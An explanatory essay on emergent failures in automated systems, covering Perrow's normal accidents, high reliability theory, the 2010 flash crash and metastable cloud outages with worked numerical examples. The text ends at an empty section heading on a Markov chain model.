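# Predicting and Controlling Emergent Failures in Automated Decision Systems, from Markets and Power Grids to Weapons

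## Emergent failures, and what it means to predict or control one

An automated decision system is a program or device that acts on the world by rule or by learned policy, without a human approving each action. Such systems include trading programs, relays that disconnect power lines, software that restarts failed servers, and some weapons. They often break down for ordinary reasons, such as a worn part or a programming mistake. Sometimes, though, the parts mostly work as intended, and the harm comes from how they interact. The 2010 flash crash in American shares and the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal are examples. Sociologists and engineers have argued since about 1980 over whether people inside a system can foresee this kind of breakdown, and whether they can do much about it.

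A hypothetical example shows the mechanism. Two investment firms each own 10,000 shares in the same company, which trade at $100 in the morning. To limit losses, each firm runs a program that sells 1,000 shares whenever the price has fallen by at least 1% since that program's last sale, or since the morning if it has not sold yet. Each sale lowers the price by 2%, and no new buyers arrive in the few seconds the example covers.

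- A pension fund with no connection to either firm sells some shares, and the price drops to $98.
- Program A registers a 2% fall and sells. The price goes to $96.04.
- Program B registers a fall of nearly 4% since the morning and sells. The price goes to $94.12.
- Program A now finds the price 2% below where its own last sale left it, so it sells again, at which point B does too.

After twenty sales both firms have run out of shares and the price is near $65.

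Nothing like this happens when only one of the programs is running. Program A sells once, the price settles at $96.04, and the rule never fires again, because the rule ignores the program's own effect on the price. Anyone testing A alone would correctly conclude that it was cautious.

The fall to $65 is an emergent failure, which is a system-wide failure produced by interactions among parts, most of which work as designed. In a component failure, by contrast, one part does something its builders did not intend (a valve sticks, or a program sells 100,000 shares instead of 1,000), and fixing the part fixes the problem. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) gives a real example of an emergent failure, the Mars Polar Lander. The spacecraft's legs sent out spurious signals as they unfolded during the descent, which engineers had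 expected. The onboard software, following its specification, took the signals to mean that the craft had landed and shut down the engines too early. The craft crashed even though the legs, the software and the engines all met their requirements.

The pension fund's sale was the trigger, the event that starts a failure. The back-and-forth between the two programs was the sustaining loop, the feedback that keeps a failure going or growing after the trigger has passed. By the time A made its second sale, the pension fund had left the market, so telling it to stop would have achieved nothing.

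### Who is predicting, and what

An insider is anyone acting within the system, whether as a participant, an operator or a designer. The firm that owns program A is a participant. It knows its own rule and can watch the price. An operator runs all or part of the system. The stock exchange is one, and it receives every order from both firms but doesn't know the rules that generate them. Designers set the rules for one program or for the whole exchange, and do most of their work before trading starts.

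"Prediction" also covers several different things. One is susceptibility, or which configurations can fail at all. The pair of programs in the example can fail because a single sale moves the price by 2%, more than the 1% that triggers the other program. Anyone who knew both rules could work this out on paper, but neither firm knows the other's rule. Another is timing, or when the failure will start. This depends on when a pension fund decides to sell, and neither program contains any information about that. A third is the course of the failure, or how far it will go. This depends on how many shares the two firms hold and how soon buyers come back, so a forecaster with good data could estimate it roughly.

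*Challenges in Complex Systems Science* (San Miguel, Johnson and colleagues, 2012) adds three general reasons for caution. Forecasts of a system's state at a given moment quickly become inaccurate when small errors in the starting measurements grow, as they do with weather. Probabilities based on past frequencies don't suit very rare events. In social systems, the forecast can also change the outcome. If the exchange announced that a crash was likely at noon, the two firms might prevent it by switching their programs off, or bring it forward by both selling at eleven.

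Control comes in four kinds, and each works differently here.

- Prevention happens beforehand. If B's designer sets its threshold at 3% instead of 1%, the same pension fund sale leads to three further sales rather than twenty, and the price stops at $92.24.
- Steering means redirecting a failure under way. After each program has sold once, A's owner could cut its sales to 400 shares. If a sale of that size moves the price by only 0.8%, program B doesn't respond and the price settles a little above $93.
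- Halting means stopping the process outright. An exchange that suspends trading once the price is 10% below the morning's would step in after the fifth sale, at $88.58.
- Recovery means getting back to normal operation, and a halt doesn't deliver it. When trading reopens, program B still finds the price 2% below its own last sale, and it sells, unless buyers have arrived or someone has changed a rule in the meantime.

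Whether anyone can control the failure depends on who is acting and whether they are trying to prevent it, stop it or steer it. B's designer could have prevented most of the damage by changing one number, without knowing when trouble would come. The exchange could halt the fall without understanding it. A's owner could steer the outcome, but only by guessing B's threshold and acting within seconds. Control theorists use "controllable" more strictly, to mean that the available inputs can move a system from any state to any other. A system can fail that test and still have a working off switch. Much of the older argument about accidents looks different once these questions are separated.

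### Perrow's case that some accidents are normal

Charles Perrow, an American sociologist who studied the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, took the pessimistic position in that argument. He first set it out in an article, *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981), and expanded it in his book *Normal Accidents* (1984). Four things went wrong at the plant. According to Perrow's later encyclopedia entry, *Accidents, Normal*, three of them had happened before, and the staff would have handled any one of them easily. Together they produced instrument readings that were correct but misleading. The operators followed their training and cut back the emergency cooling water, and over half of the core melted.

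Perrow traced accidents like this to two properties of the system. Interactive complexity is the extent to which parts affect one another along paths that nobody planned or can easily observe. It is high in a chemical plant that uses waste heat from one stage to warm another, and low in an assembly line. Tight coupling means that one event leads to the next so quickly and directly that there is little time or slack to intervene. A system can have one property without the other. On Perrow's account, a dam is tightly coupled but simple, so when it fails people understand why. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so someone can cover for an absent teacher, and a dean can take back a bad decision. His claim is about systems that have both properties, such as nuclear plants, and he later suggested that global financial markets might have both too.

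The argument that nobody can design these accidents out starts from the fact that nothing people build is perfect, so small failures keep occurring. In a complex system, some of them will eventually combine in a way that no designer listed, and there are too many possible combinations to train operators for. Operators facing such a combination usually assume that something familiar is happening and act accordingly, and tight coupling leaves them too little time to discover the mistake. Adding safeguards doesn't solve the problem, because each alarm or backup is another part that can interact with the rest. At Three Mile Island, one of the four failures was in a newly installed safety device. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because the possibility of them comes with the system, though he thought they were rare.

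Perrow also argued that systems that are both complex and tightly coupled need conflicting kinds of authority. Tight coupling requires central command, because events move fast and only the top of the organisation has the whole picture. But people close to the equipment also need authority to act, because only they can make sense of a strange interaction in a complex system. Perrow doubted that one organisation could centralise and delegate authority at once. He recommended redesigning, sharply reducing or abandoning the most dangerous technologies, and in *Fukushima and the inevitability of accidents* (2011) he still maintained that some systems "cannot be made safe, regardless of human effort".

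Perrow thought a system's susceptibility to such accidents was predictable, and he charted industries by complexity and coupling to show where the danger was. In 1981 he forecast about sixteen further serious accidents or near accidents at American nuclear plants over the next five years, although "near accident" is loose enough that scoring the forecast would be hard. He thought operators could not foresee when an accident would happen or how it would unfold. He ruled out control mainly by operators, since designers and owners could still simplify a system, loosen its coupling or close it.

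Perrow's own evidence is mixed even on the course of the accident. In September 1977 operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had cut back the cooling water in much the same circumstances, but avoided a similar accident because the plant was running at about 9% of capacity. Michelson, an engineer at another utility, had separately written a memo describing the sequence that later occurred at Three Mile Island. It reached the federal regulator in November 1977 and the reactor's manufacturer the following April, eleven months before the accident. Perrow answered that warnings stand out only in retrospect, and that the regulator was receiving some 2,000 event reports a year from utilities with no workable system for analysing them. That seems a good defence of the operators, who never heard of Michelson's warning. It is a weaker defence of the claim that nobody could have anticipated the accident,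 because Michelson had anticipated it quite precisely.

### The high reliability reply, and Sagan's test

Researchers at Berkeley took the other side. Roberts, Todd La Porte and Gene Rochlin began the work in the mid-1980s, according to Roberts's *Advancing Organizational Reliability*. They looked for organisations that ran hazardous technology with very few accidents, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, and asked what these had in common. The shared traits included deep technical expertise, constant attention to small problems, and a willingness to learn from them. The researchers' answer to Perrow's dilemma was that authority can move. The hierarchy runs things in quiet periods, and in a crisis decisions pass to whoever knows the equipment. On a carrier, for example, even the most junior sailor can abort a landing.

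Leveson and her co-authors, engineers and organisation scholars critical of both camps, explain why that last example works. The sailor can only change things towards a safe state, and usually over empty sea. Pilots at a busy airport can also break off a landing, but some who did so came too close to aircraft taking off on a crossing runway. A local halt, including an automated system's emergency stop, is reliable when stopping is safe and the rest of the system doesn't depend on the halted part continuing.

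Leveson and colleagues object more broadly that choosing organisations for their good records can't show that the observed habits caused those records. The chosen organisations also had unusual advantages in their stable technology and in staff who knew nearly everything technical about their own operations. The carriers, which the researchers observed in peacetime, were free to cancel flights in bad weather. The two investment firms have none of these advantages, and neither could discover the other's rule through its own diligence.

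The two views lead to different predictions about control from inside. If Perrow is right, better training and more backups in a complex, tightly coupled system will reduce accidents only to a certain level, and reducing them further will require redesigning the system. If the Berkeley group is right, organisations running the same technology should have very different accident records depending on how they run it, and the best should have close to zero accidents.

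Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, came closest to a direct test in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He chose the American nuclear arsenal because it seemed unlikely to support Perrow's theory. There had never been an accidental nuclear war or detonation, and no organisation had stronger reasons to be careful. In formerly classified archives, he found a long series of close calls, which he examined in light of each theory. *Machine Failing*, a 2024 article on military software, describes a false alarm of this kind from 1979, when training data entered the missile warning computers just as a circuit briefly failed at a ground station, and the United States took the first steps towards retaliation.

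Sagan concluded that high reliability theory fared worse than Perrow's. He added his own reasons for pessimism. Units protected their own interests, so training suffered and lessons from accidents went unlearned. He later argued that redundant safety devices may do more harm than good. But the close calls don't clearly support Perrow. Leveson's group remarks that the same archive could be read as a record of luck or of robust defences. In terms of the four kinds of control, I would describe each close call as a failure of prevention followed by a successful halt.

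On that reading, the archive is discouraging about preventing false alarms and fairly encouraging about stopping them once they start, though nobody knows how much of the stopping was luck.

### Whether anyone can measure complexity and coupling

All of this assumes that we can identify a complex, tightly coupled system before it fails. Leveson's group doubts that Perrow could. He defined complexity and coupling loosely and mostly by example, and he gave each industry a single place on his chart, although two plants in the same industry can have very different designs. The chart also fits accident rates badly. Commercial aircraft are in the dangerous corner but very rarely crash, while mining is in a safer part and has killed many people.

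Perrow's theory can be partly defended because it concerns only system accidents, which arise from unexpected interactions, and he attributed most mining deaths to ordinary component failures. A raw accident rate is therefore the wrong test. But this defence requires someone to decide after each accident which type it was. Perrow himself judged that Bhopal, Chernobyl, the *Challenger* shuttle and the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill were not true system accidents, which leaves few disasters for the theory to explain. He also admitted in his book that he might have inferred the complexity and coupling of some systems from a rough idea of how often they failed, and that the scheme needed testing on systems he hadn't examined. He later cited one such test, by Wolf and Berniker in the petroleum industry, as supporting him. He took the uneventful arrival of the year 2000 as evidence against his view.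 Many computers failed, but the failures stayed isolated, and he concluded that the world was less tightly coupled than he and others had thought.

Leveson and colleagues propose measuring the design of a particular system instead of classifying its industry. They argue that air traffic control, their main example, is safe because its designers deliberately made it loosely coupled, dividing the sky into sectors and keeping enough distance between aircraft for a controller to correct a mistake. Perrow, though more pessimistic, said something similar about air traffic control, so he and his critics agree that designers can reduce a system's susceptibility to failure. *Machine Failing* emphasizes the earliest stage of design, citing a study of military aviation mishaps in which 70 to 90 percent of safety-relevant decisions were made at the concept stage.

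The coupling between the two trading programs is the price drop caused by one program's sale divided by the drop that triggers the other program to sell. Here it is 2% divided by 1%, or 2. When the ratio falls below one, the loop dies out. The coupling is harder to measure in a real market because the price effect of a sale changes with the supply of buyers, and the trigger is usually a trade secret.

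## How trading programs produced the 2010 flash crash

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, more than 99% of the morning's offers to buy disappeared from the main contract investors use to bet on American share prices. The contract lost nearly 5% in about three and a half minutes and regained it within half an hour. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) point out in *The Flash Crash* that no economic news explained the fall or the recovery.

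An exchange keeps a list, called the order book, of offers to buy and sell that nobody has accepted. Suppose the best offer to buy is for 100 contracts at $10.00 and the next is for 100 at $9.99. Someone who wants to sell 150 at once takes all of the first offer and half of the second, and the price drops by a cent. Liquidity is the ability to trade a large amount without moving the price much, so it depends on how many offers are waiting near the current price. Market makers supply much of it by buying from people in a hurry to sell and reselling soon afterwards at a slightly higher price. They try never to own much. High-frequency traders are firms whose programs trade within thousandths of a second, and many of them act as market makers.

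The crash centred on the E-mini, a future on the S&P 500 index of large American companies. One contract was worth about $50,000, and it traded only on the electronic platform of the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME). Nobody was obliged to make a market in it. Investors could also buy the index through SPY, a fund whose shares trade on the stock exchanges.

### 6 May, minute by minute

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates futures trading, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates share trading. Their staffs published the official account of the crash, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). All times are US Eastern.

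At 2:32 p.m. on 6 May 2010, Waddell & Reed, a mutual fund company, began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in shares it owned. Prices had been dropping all day and liquidity was already thin. The company's program was set to sell 9% of the volume traded over the previous minute, with no limit on price or time. In an earlier sale of similar size, the company had used a mixture of human traders and programs that took account of price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell, compared with about twenty minutes on 6 May.

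For the first few minutes there were enough buyers. High-frequency traders and other intermediaries bought some of the contracts, and longer-term investors bought others. Arbitrageurs, who profit from small price differences between markets, bought E-mini contracts and simultaneously sold SPY or the shares in the index. Their trades spread the selling pressure from Chicago to the stock exchanges.

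Between 2:41 and 2:44 the high-frequency traders sold about 2,000 of the contracts they had accumulated, so they were competing with the program for the same buyers. They increasingly traded with one another, which the regulators' staffs compared to a game of hot potato. In the fourteen seconds from 2:45:13 they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about 49% of all contracts traded, but ended up holding only about 200 more than before.

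By 2:45:28, offers to buy totaled fewer than 1,050 contracts. Terrence Duffy (2010), chairman of the exchange's owner, told the Senate that the price had just fallen 12.75 points, a little over 1%, in about half a second as several traders sold a total of 1,100 contracts. For less than a millisecond, the gap between the best offers to buy and sell was 6.5 points, compared with the normal 0.25.

At that moment a safeguard called Stop Logic paused trading. Many traders place stop orders, which instruct an exchange to sell automatically once the price reaches a set level. These orders can trigger one another, as programs A and B did in the earlier example. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017), in a paper also called *The Flash Crash*, explain that the exchange's software paused trading when such a chain would have carried the E-mini outside a range of 6 points. For five seconds traders could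 enter, change or cancel orders, but none went through. Trading then reopened with an auction like the one that starts each day. Prices steadied at 2:45:33 and soon began to climb, although Waddell & Reed's program kept selling until about 2:51.

The pause covered the futures contract, and the trouble in individual shares got worse after it. Many of the firms that normally bought and sold shares all day had programs that stopped trading after a large price move, so that staff could check the data and add up their risks. Stopping was sensible for each firm, but the share market couldn't function without most of its market makers. Incoming orders, including many stop orders from small investors, traded against stub quotes, which are offers to buy or sell at absurd prices that market makers post only because a rule requires them to quote a price. Accenture shares traded at $39.98 at 2:46 p.m.,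 at one cent at 2:49, and at $39.51 by 2:50. Apple shares briefly traded at nearly $100,000.

Between 2:40 and 3:00, investors made over 20,000 trades in more than 300 shares and funds at prices at least 60% away from those of 2:40. The exchanges and the brokers' own regulatory body later cancelled these trades as clearly erroneous. Sales at a 50% discount stood because they fell short of the 60% cutoff. By 3:08 the E-mini was close to its level before the drop.

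### The volume rule in numbers

A program that sells only 9% of trading volume can still cause trouble because that volume includes its own sales and other traders' later trades of the contracts it sold.

Suppose everyone else trades 10,000 contracts a minute for unrelated reasons. The program sells 900 in its first minute. If the buyers keep them, the next minute's target is 9% of 10,900, or 981, and the rate soon settles at 989. But if the buyers are high-frequency traders who resell to one another within seconds, each contract the program sells may add five or fifteen contracts to the volume.

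| Volume added per contract the program sells | Sales in minute 1 | Minute 2 | Minute 3 | Minute 4 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 981 | 988 | 989 | settles at 989 |
| 5 | 900 | 1,305 | 1,487 | 1,569 | settles at 1,636 |
| 15 | 900 | 2,115 | 3,755 | 5,970 | keeps growing |

Each minute's extra sales equal the previous minute's extra sales multiplied by 0.09 and by the number in the left-hand column. If 0.09 times that number is below one, the feedback dies away and the program settles at a faster but steady rate of selling. If it is above one, which takes a little over eleven trades per contract, the program keeps accelerating until it has nothing left to sell.

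The official figures suggest that the real loop stayed below that level for most of the fall. A program in the bottom row would have sold all 75,000 contracts within eight minutes. Waddell & Reed's program had sold about 35,000 after thirteen minutes, or roughly 2,700 a minute, which implies a total volume of around 30,000 a minute if it was meeting its target. The burst of hot-potato trading came only in the last seconds before the pause. This check is rough because nobody has published how many trades each of the program's sales led to, and the 10,000 is an invented figure. Still, it suggests that the volume rule amplified the selling but did not sustain a runaway loop on its own for the full thirteen minutes.

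Trading after the pause gives a stronger reason to doubt that the volume rule fully explains the crash. The program sold its remaining 40,000 contracts in about six minutes, well over twice as fast as before, and prices rose the whole time. Fast selling pushed prices down only while buyers were scarce.

So there must have been another loop, in which falling prices drove buyers away and each sale then moved the price further. According to the joint report, longer-term sellers sold a net total of over 80,000 contracts during the thirteen-minute fall, while longer-term buyers bought about 50,000, leaving roughly 30,000 for other traders to buy. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the intermediaries' combined holdings never exceeded 6,000 contracts on any of the four days they studied, so arbitrageurs and other opportunistic traders must have bought most of the rest. According to the economic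 theory they cite, the intermediaries' capacity was so small because being ready to buy at every moment is expensive. Market makers therefore keep enough capacity for an ordinary day, and an unusually large seller finds buyers only after the price has fallen far enough to attract them. By 2:45:28, the remaining offers to buy covered fewer than 1,100 contracts, about 1% of the number that morning.

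### The dispute over causes

According to the official account, a large sale carried out carelessly while traders were nervous triggered the crash, and the volume rule and the retreat of buyers created the feedback. Later researchers have mostly accepted that the sale mattered, but they disagree about what turned it into a crash.

Kirilenko and colleagues examined the role of high-frequency traders. Two of the researchers had worked for the CFTC and two had been its contractors. They had data on every E-mini transaction from 3 to 6 May, including the buyer's and seller's accounts and the time to the nearest second. They classified accounts as intermediaries if, from 3 to 5 May, their holdings never grew large and kept returning to a typical level. Using only those days kept trading during the crash from affecting the classification. They then compared changes in these traders' holdings with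 changes in the price, second by second.

High-frequency traders' buying and selling tracked price changes in the same way during the crash as on the days before. They tended to buy during the seconds when the price rose and sell during the seconds when it fell. They also took a disproportionate share of the last contracts available at a given price, just before the price moved. This fits the theory that they react slightly sooner than others and trade against offers that slower market makers haven't yet updated. The slower market makers normally did the opposite, buying as prices fell, but their pattern changed during the crash.

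This does not rule out a contribution by high-frequency traders, and the paper's wording about their role has changed over the years. An early version, *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues, 2011), concluded that these traders did not trigger the crash but made it worse by the way they responded to the selling. In the May 2014 version, Kirilenko and colleagues wrote that the traders had contributed by demanding immediate trades ahead of others. In the abstract of the 2017 version, they reported only that the traders' pattern of trading did not change. These statements can all be true, because unchanged behaviour rules out a malfunction but not a contribution. Program A never changed its rule either, and it still helped to drive the price down.

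Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen emphasize the role of arbitrage. A seller in Chicago can normally reach buyers in every connected market, because arbitrageurs buy in Chicago and sell elsewhere. If they stop, the seller has only the local buyers. In *The Flash Crash* (2019), Menkveld and Yueshen offer what they call suggestive evidence that this happened, and conclude that it was very costly for the large seller, Waddell & Reed. They used the firm's trading records and order-book data at 25-millisecond intervals. In a summary on INSEAD Knowledge, they write that share prices on different exchanges had diverged just before the crash, and that the shares affected first were also the first to crash.

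The trading records also cast some doubt on the view that the seller was reckless. Half of the program's orders were limit orders, which wait in the book for someone to accept them, and half were market orders, which take whatever price is available. Kirilenko and colleagues attribute this finding to an earlier version of Menkveld and Yueshen's paper, and contrast it with a claim by the market data firm Nanex that the program never took existing offers.

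Menkveld and Yueshen's timing evidence is the best reason to take the arbitrage explanation seriously, but it does not establish the direction of causation. Arbitrage is risky when prices are jumping, because the second half of the trade may go through at a much worse price than the first. Arbitrageurs might therefore stop trading a share before it falls sharply, even if their departure did little to cause the fall.

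In 2015, five years after the crash, the American authorities accused Navinder Sarao, a futures trader based in London, of spoofing, which means placing large orders with the intention of cancelling them, to give a false impression of supply. He allegedly kept big offers to sell E-mini contracts in the order book at prices too far from the market for anyone to accept. The government's experts argued that such imbalances significantly affect later prices, and that his orders had contributed to the crash. In November 2016 he pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud, but how much his spoofing mattered on 6 May is still an open question.

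Aldrich and colleagues tested the government's theory before the plea. They bought the exchange's record of the order book and matched it with data on SPY. The record covers ten price levels on each side, with every event timed to the millisecond. They confirmed that offers to sell outweighed offers to buy in the hour before the crash, but only at prices deep in the book, which is consistent with Sarao's alleged orders. They then checked whether deep imbalances predicted later prices on various sample days. They found little or no relationship, and any they could detect was minuscule.

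That is fairly good evidence against Sarao as a main cause, but it isn't conclusive. A relationship that is absent on ordinary days might appear under stress, and Aldrich and colleagues concede that nobody can rule out that some programs were reading the deep part of the book and withdrew because of it. They add that even if the crash would not have happened without Sarao, nobody, including him, could have foreseen it. Their simulation supports the official account, though with a different emphasis. In the simulation, the chance of another flash crash depends on the ratio of fast traders who use up liquidity to slower investors who trade on what they think a share is worth.

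Their data also revealed a reporting delay that earlier studies had missed. At about the time the crash began, reports of SPY trades started reaching the public data feed late, so traders relying on it saw increasingly old prices. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the late reports began to carry a label marking them as delayed, as the rules required. The recovery started immediately afterwards. Perhaps traders withdrew because they couldn't trust their data and came back once they could tell which prices were old. Or perhaps the rush of trading slowed the reporting. Aldrich and colleagues call the first explanation "preliminary and tenuous", but it matters for control because it offers a rival account of the rebound, which most people credit to the five-second pause. The relabelling came shortly after the pause, so it is also possible that the pause was necessary but not sufficient.

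More precisely timed records could separate these accounts. A signal travels between Chicago and the New Jersey data centres in a few thousandths of a second, so records timed to the nearest second can't show whether arbitrageurs left before the steep fall or because of it. Kirilenko and colleagues' records also contain only completed trades, so they don't show withdrawn offers. Comparison with other days helps too. On 9 August 2011, the market was under similar stress and prices followed a similar path for most of the hour, but there was no crash. When Aldrich and colleagues wrote, that was the busiest day for messages in the exchange's history, so heavy message traffic and nervous investors were not enough to cause a crash.

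The trading programs' code would be the most useful evidence, since it determined whether a program withdrew in response to a price move, a stale feed or an imbalance deep in the order book. The firms have kept that code private. Until outsiders can examine it, the official account is the best-supported description of the trigger. Kirilenko's group has the best evidence on how high-frequency traders behaved, and the arbitrage account is a plausible but unproven explanation of why the selling met so few buyers.

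### What each insider could have known at 2:40 p.m.

At 2:40 the steep part of the fall was a minute or two away. Waddell & Reed knew more than anyone else, because it knew its own rule and how much it still had to sell. With a table like the one above, it could have worked out in advance that a program with a volume target and no price limit sells faster when other traders pass contracts among themselves. But it could not see that they were doing so, because the public feed showed prices, trades and the quantities on offer within ten price steps of the last trade, without names. A thousand contracts changing hands among the same few firms looked the same as a thousand contracts going to new owners.

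The CME was better placed because its records had an account number for each side of every trade. It could in principle have calculated that one account was building the largest one-day change in position of the year, and that intermediaries were trading mostly with each other. But it didn't know the 9% rule, and it ran only one of the markets involved. The gap between buying and selling prices, which is the gauge people usually watch, would have reassured it. Duffy testified that this gap was at its minimum for most of the hour and that the market traded "in a largely orderly manner". He had an interest in saying so, but the figure is probably right, and it shows that the gap can be narrow even when there are very few offers behind it.

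Even a warning based on the size of the sale would have been hard to act on. The joint report counted only two single-day sales in the E-mini as large or larger over the preceding year, and neither ended in a crash like this one. The researchers who proposed an indicator called VPIN say it was at abnormal levels for hours before the crash, but others dispute whether anyone could have relied on it at the time.

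Regulators knew the least about what was happening. On the day of the crash, the SEC and the CFTC could announce only that they were reviewing some unusual trading (SEC, 2010). They published preliminary findings twelve days later and their joint report nearly five months after the crash (SEC, 2010). The worst phase lasted under five minutes, and a regulator at 2:40 could have had an opinion about how fragile the market was but known very little else.

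The exchange might have recognised that the market was susceptible to a crash, but no one could have confidently predicted when it would happen. How it unfolded depended on programs whose rules were scattered among hundreds of firms. The trading pause still came at a useful moment because the exchange had decided years earlier what size of price jump was unacceptable.

### Smaller flash crashes

How often flash crashes happen depends heavily on how they are defined. *Abrupt Rise of New Machine Ecology Beyond Human Response Time* (Johnson et al., 2013) found 18,520 sudden rises and falls in American share prices from 2006 to 2011, counting any move of more than 0.8% within 1.5 seconds made up of at least ten consecutive steps in the same direction. A much stricter measure is how often an exchange intervened. In 2010 the CME's Stop Logic paused trading 77 times across all its futures, including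 25 times in agricultural contracts, 22 in energy and only 8 in equities. That count also includes upward jumps, and some moves that might have ended without a pause.

Most of the tiny crashes probably work differently from the one on 6 May. *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (Golub, Keane and Poon, 2012) examines the four most volatile months of roughly the same period and attributes the crashes mainly to intermarket sweep orders. Such an order takes the offers on one exchange, level after level, without checking whether another exchange has a better price. If the order book is thin, the price collapses, then recovers when new offers arrive. These crashes resemble the Chicago episode in their lack of buyers, but a single order can cause one without a sustaining loop.

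Brogaard and colleagues (2018), in *High Frequency Trading and Extreme Price Movements*, suggest why small events usually stay small. When one share's price moved sharply, high-frequency traders on the Nasdaq exchange tended to trade against the move, which dampened it. When several shares moved sharply at the same time, the same traders took more liquidity than they supplied. If this holds generally, thousands of harmless single-share crashes are poor evidence of how likely a market-wide crash is, because high-frequency traders' behaviour reverses when shares crash together.

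The larger crashes since 2010 have had various triggers. In 2013 hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to report explosions at the White House, and American shares dropped until the agency denied the report. Sterling plunged within minutes in October 2016, and the Bank for International Settlements described it as one of a series of such events, which had spread to markets once considered too large and liquid for them. In May 2022 a Citigroup trader in London who meant to sell $58 million of shares made an input error, and weak internal checks allowed the bank's program to sell $1.4 billion before he cancelled the order, briefly pushing down share prices across Europe. As in 2010, the program kept selling as the market fell because it was instructed to complete the order.

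## Why cloud outages outlast their triggers

On 6 May 2010 the futures market recovered within half an hour of a five-second trading pause. Large computing services often take much longer to recover, even after engineers have removed the trigger. In October 2025 engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), a cloud provider, repaired a faulty directory entry at 2:25 in the morning. The disruption lasted until 2:20 that afternoon, according to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025).

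A metastable failure is a degraded state that a system's own feedback maintains after the trigger is gone. *Metastable failures in distributed systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021) introduced the term for computer systems and illustrated it with simplified versions of failures at Facebook. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) refined the term and describes a service as being in one of three states.

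- In the stable state, the load is low enough that the service recovers from any temporary overload by itself.
- In the vulnerable state, the service works normally, but a temporary overload can tip it into failure.
- In the failed state, the service has more work than it can handle and completes very little of it, and ending the original overload doesn't help.

Suppose a database can answer 300 requests a second. Engineers add a cache, a store of recent answers that handles 90% of requests, so the service can now accept 3,000 a second because only 300 reach the database. If the cache loses its contents, the database receives far more requests than it can answer. They time out, and since only successful answers refill the cache, the cache stays empty. Huang and colleagues use the same figures to explain why operators run services in this vulnerable state all the time. Keeping this service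 out of it would mean rejecting nine requests in ten or buying a much bigger database.

Bronson and colleagues call the sustaining loop, rather than the trigger, the root cause of such a failure. They argue that many triggers can lead to the same failed state, so removing the loop is likely to prevent more outages than removing any one trigger (quoted in Brooker 2021). An outage needs both a trigger and a loop, so which one to call the root cause is partly a matter of choice, but choosing the loop corrects a common mistake. Huang and colleagues found that many engineers start by undoing the change that triggered the outage, which isn't enough once the loop is running.

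### How common these failures are

Huang and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports for signs of metastable failure: a temporary trigger, a mechanism that kept the service overloaded afterwards, and a typical repair such as cutting the load. They found 21 such failures, including four each at AWS, Google and Microsoft. The total of 22 they report appears to include one more from Twitter, where some of them worked.

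Engineers' errors and undetected bugs accounted for about 45% of the triggers. About 35% of the incidents involved a spike in load, and 45% had more than one trigger. In just over half of the incidents, retries formed the sustaining loop, as programs that got no answer sent the same request again. The outages most often lasted 4 to 10 hours, though one at IBM lasted more than three days.

These figures probably overstate how long a typical metastable failure lasts, because companies tend to publish reports only about severe outages. Many reports also lacked detail, so the researchers had to use their judgment, and they marked several cases as only plausible. One case, which lasted about ten minutes on a database cluster running at 10% to 30% of capacity, doesn't fit their own definition because the cluster recovered by itself once the trigger ended. At least 4 of the 15 major AWS outages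 in the previous decade were metastable, which is a more informative figure because it is a share of a known total.

In the Twitter case, engineers ran a test on a busy day that pushed a core service to its peak load. Longer queues took up more memory, so the software spent more time on garbage collection (finding and freeing memory that programs no longer need). This slowed the service and made the queues even longer. The engineers cut the load three times, but the success rate stayed below target until the service restarted. In data from three normal days, longer queues also tended to occur with longer garbage collection, and longer garbage collection with slower responses. An operator could therefore have seen the parts of the loop before the failure, but not the load at which it would sustain itself.

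### A retry storm in numbers

*Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues, 2025) works through a small example of a retry loop. One server answers an average of 10 requests a second, and clients send 9.5. A client that has waited 9 seconds without an answer sends its request again, up to three times, while the old copy stays in the queue.

In the simulation, arrivals jump to 20 a second for 200 seconds and then return to 9.5. During the spike, about 10 more requests arrive each second than the server can answer, so the queue passes 90 within roughly nine seconds. A request behind 90 others waits about 9 seconds, and one behind 100 waits about 10. By the time the server reaches it, the client has stopped waiting and sent another copy. The server still processes the original, and later the copy.

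If clients never retried, the spike would do little lasting harm. At the normal load, the server has spare capacity for 0.5 requests a second, so a queue of 100 would empty in about 200 seconds. With retries, each request can join the queue four times, so 9.5 new requests a second can become as many as 38. In the simulation, the queue was still full 600 seconds after the spike ended, and the server was doing almost no useful work.

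Alvaro and colleagues found that cutting arrivals to 8 a second after the spike restores service quickly. Retries add little load in their mathematical model because it limits the number of requests waiting for a retry at any one time to 20. Each waiting request goes back into the queue about once every 12 seconds on average, so 20 of them add about 1.7 requests a second, compared with the 24 a second that retries would add if every request were sent four times.

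| New requests a second | Requests waiting for a retry | Retries a second | Total arriving | Effect with a capacity of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.5 | 0 | 0 | 9.5 | the queue shrinks slowly |
| 9.5 | 20 | 1.7 | 11.2 | the queue stays full |
| 8 | 20 | 1.7 | 9.7 | the queue shrinks, and retries then fall too |

At 9.5 new requests a second, the queue stops shrinking once more than six requests are waiting. At 8 a second, that takes more than 24 waiting requests, which is more than the model allows. A real service might have many more waiting, and would then need a larger cut in new requests. The simulation, which tracks requests individually, also recovered quickly at 8, so the result doesn't come only from the model's limit on waiting requests. But it is specific to this set-up.

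Huang and colleagues offer a much more cautious rule. A service can't get stuck if its normal load is below its capacity divided by the largest factor by which the loop can multiply work. Here that is 10 divided by 4, or 2.5 requests a second. To get that guarantee, an operator would have to leave three quarters of the server's capacity idle, which helps explain why operators accept the risk. If retries are unlimited, the rule can't guarantee safety at any load.

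### What the Markov chain model predicts

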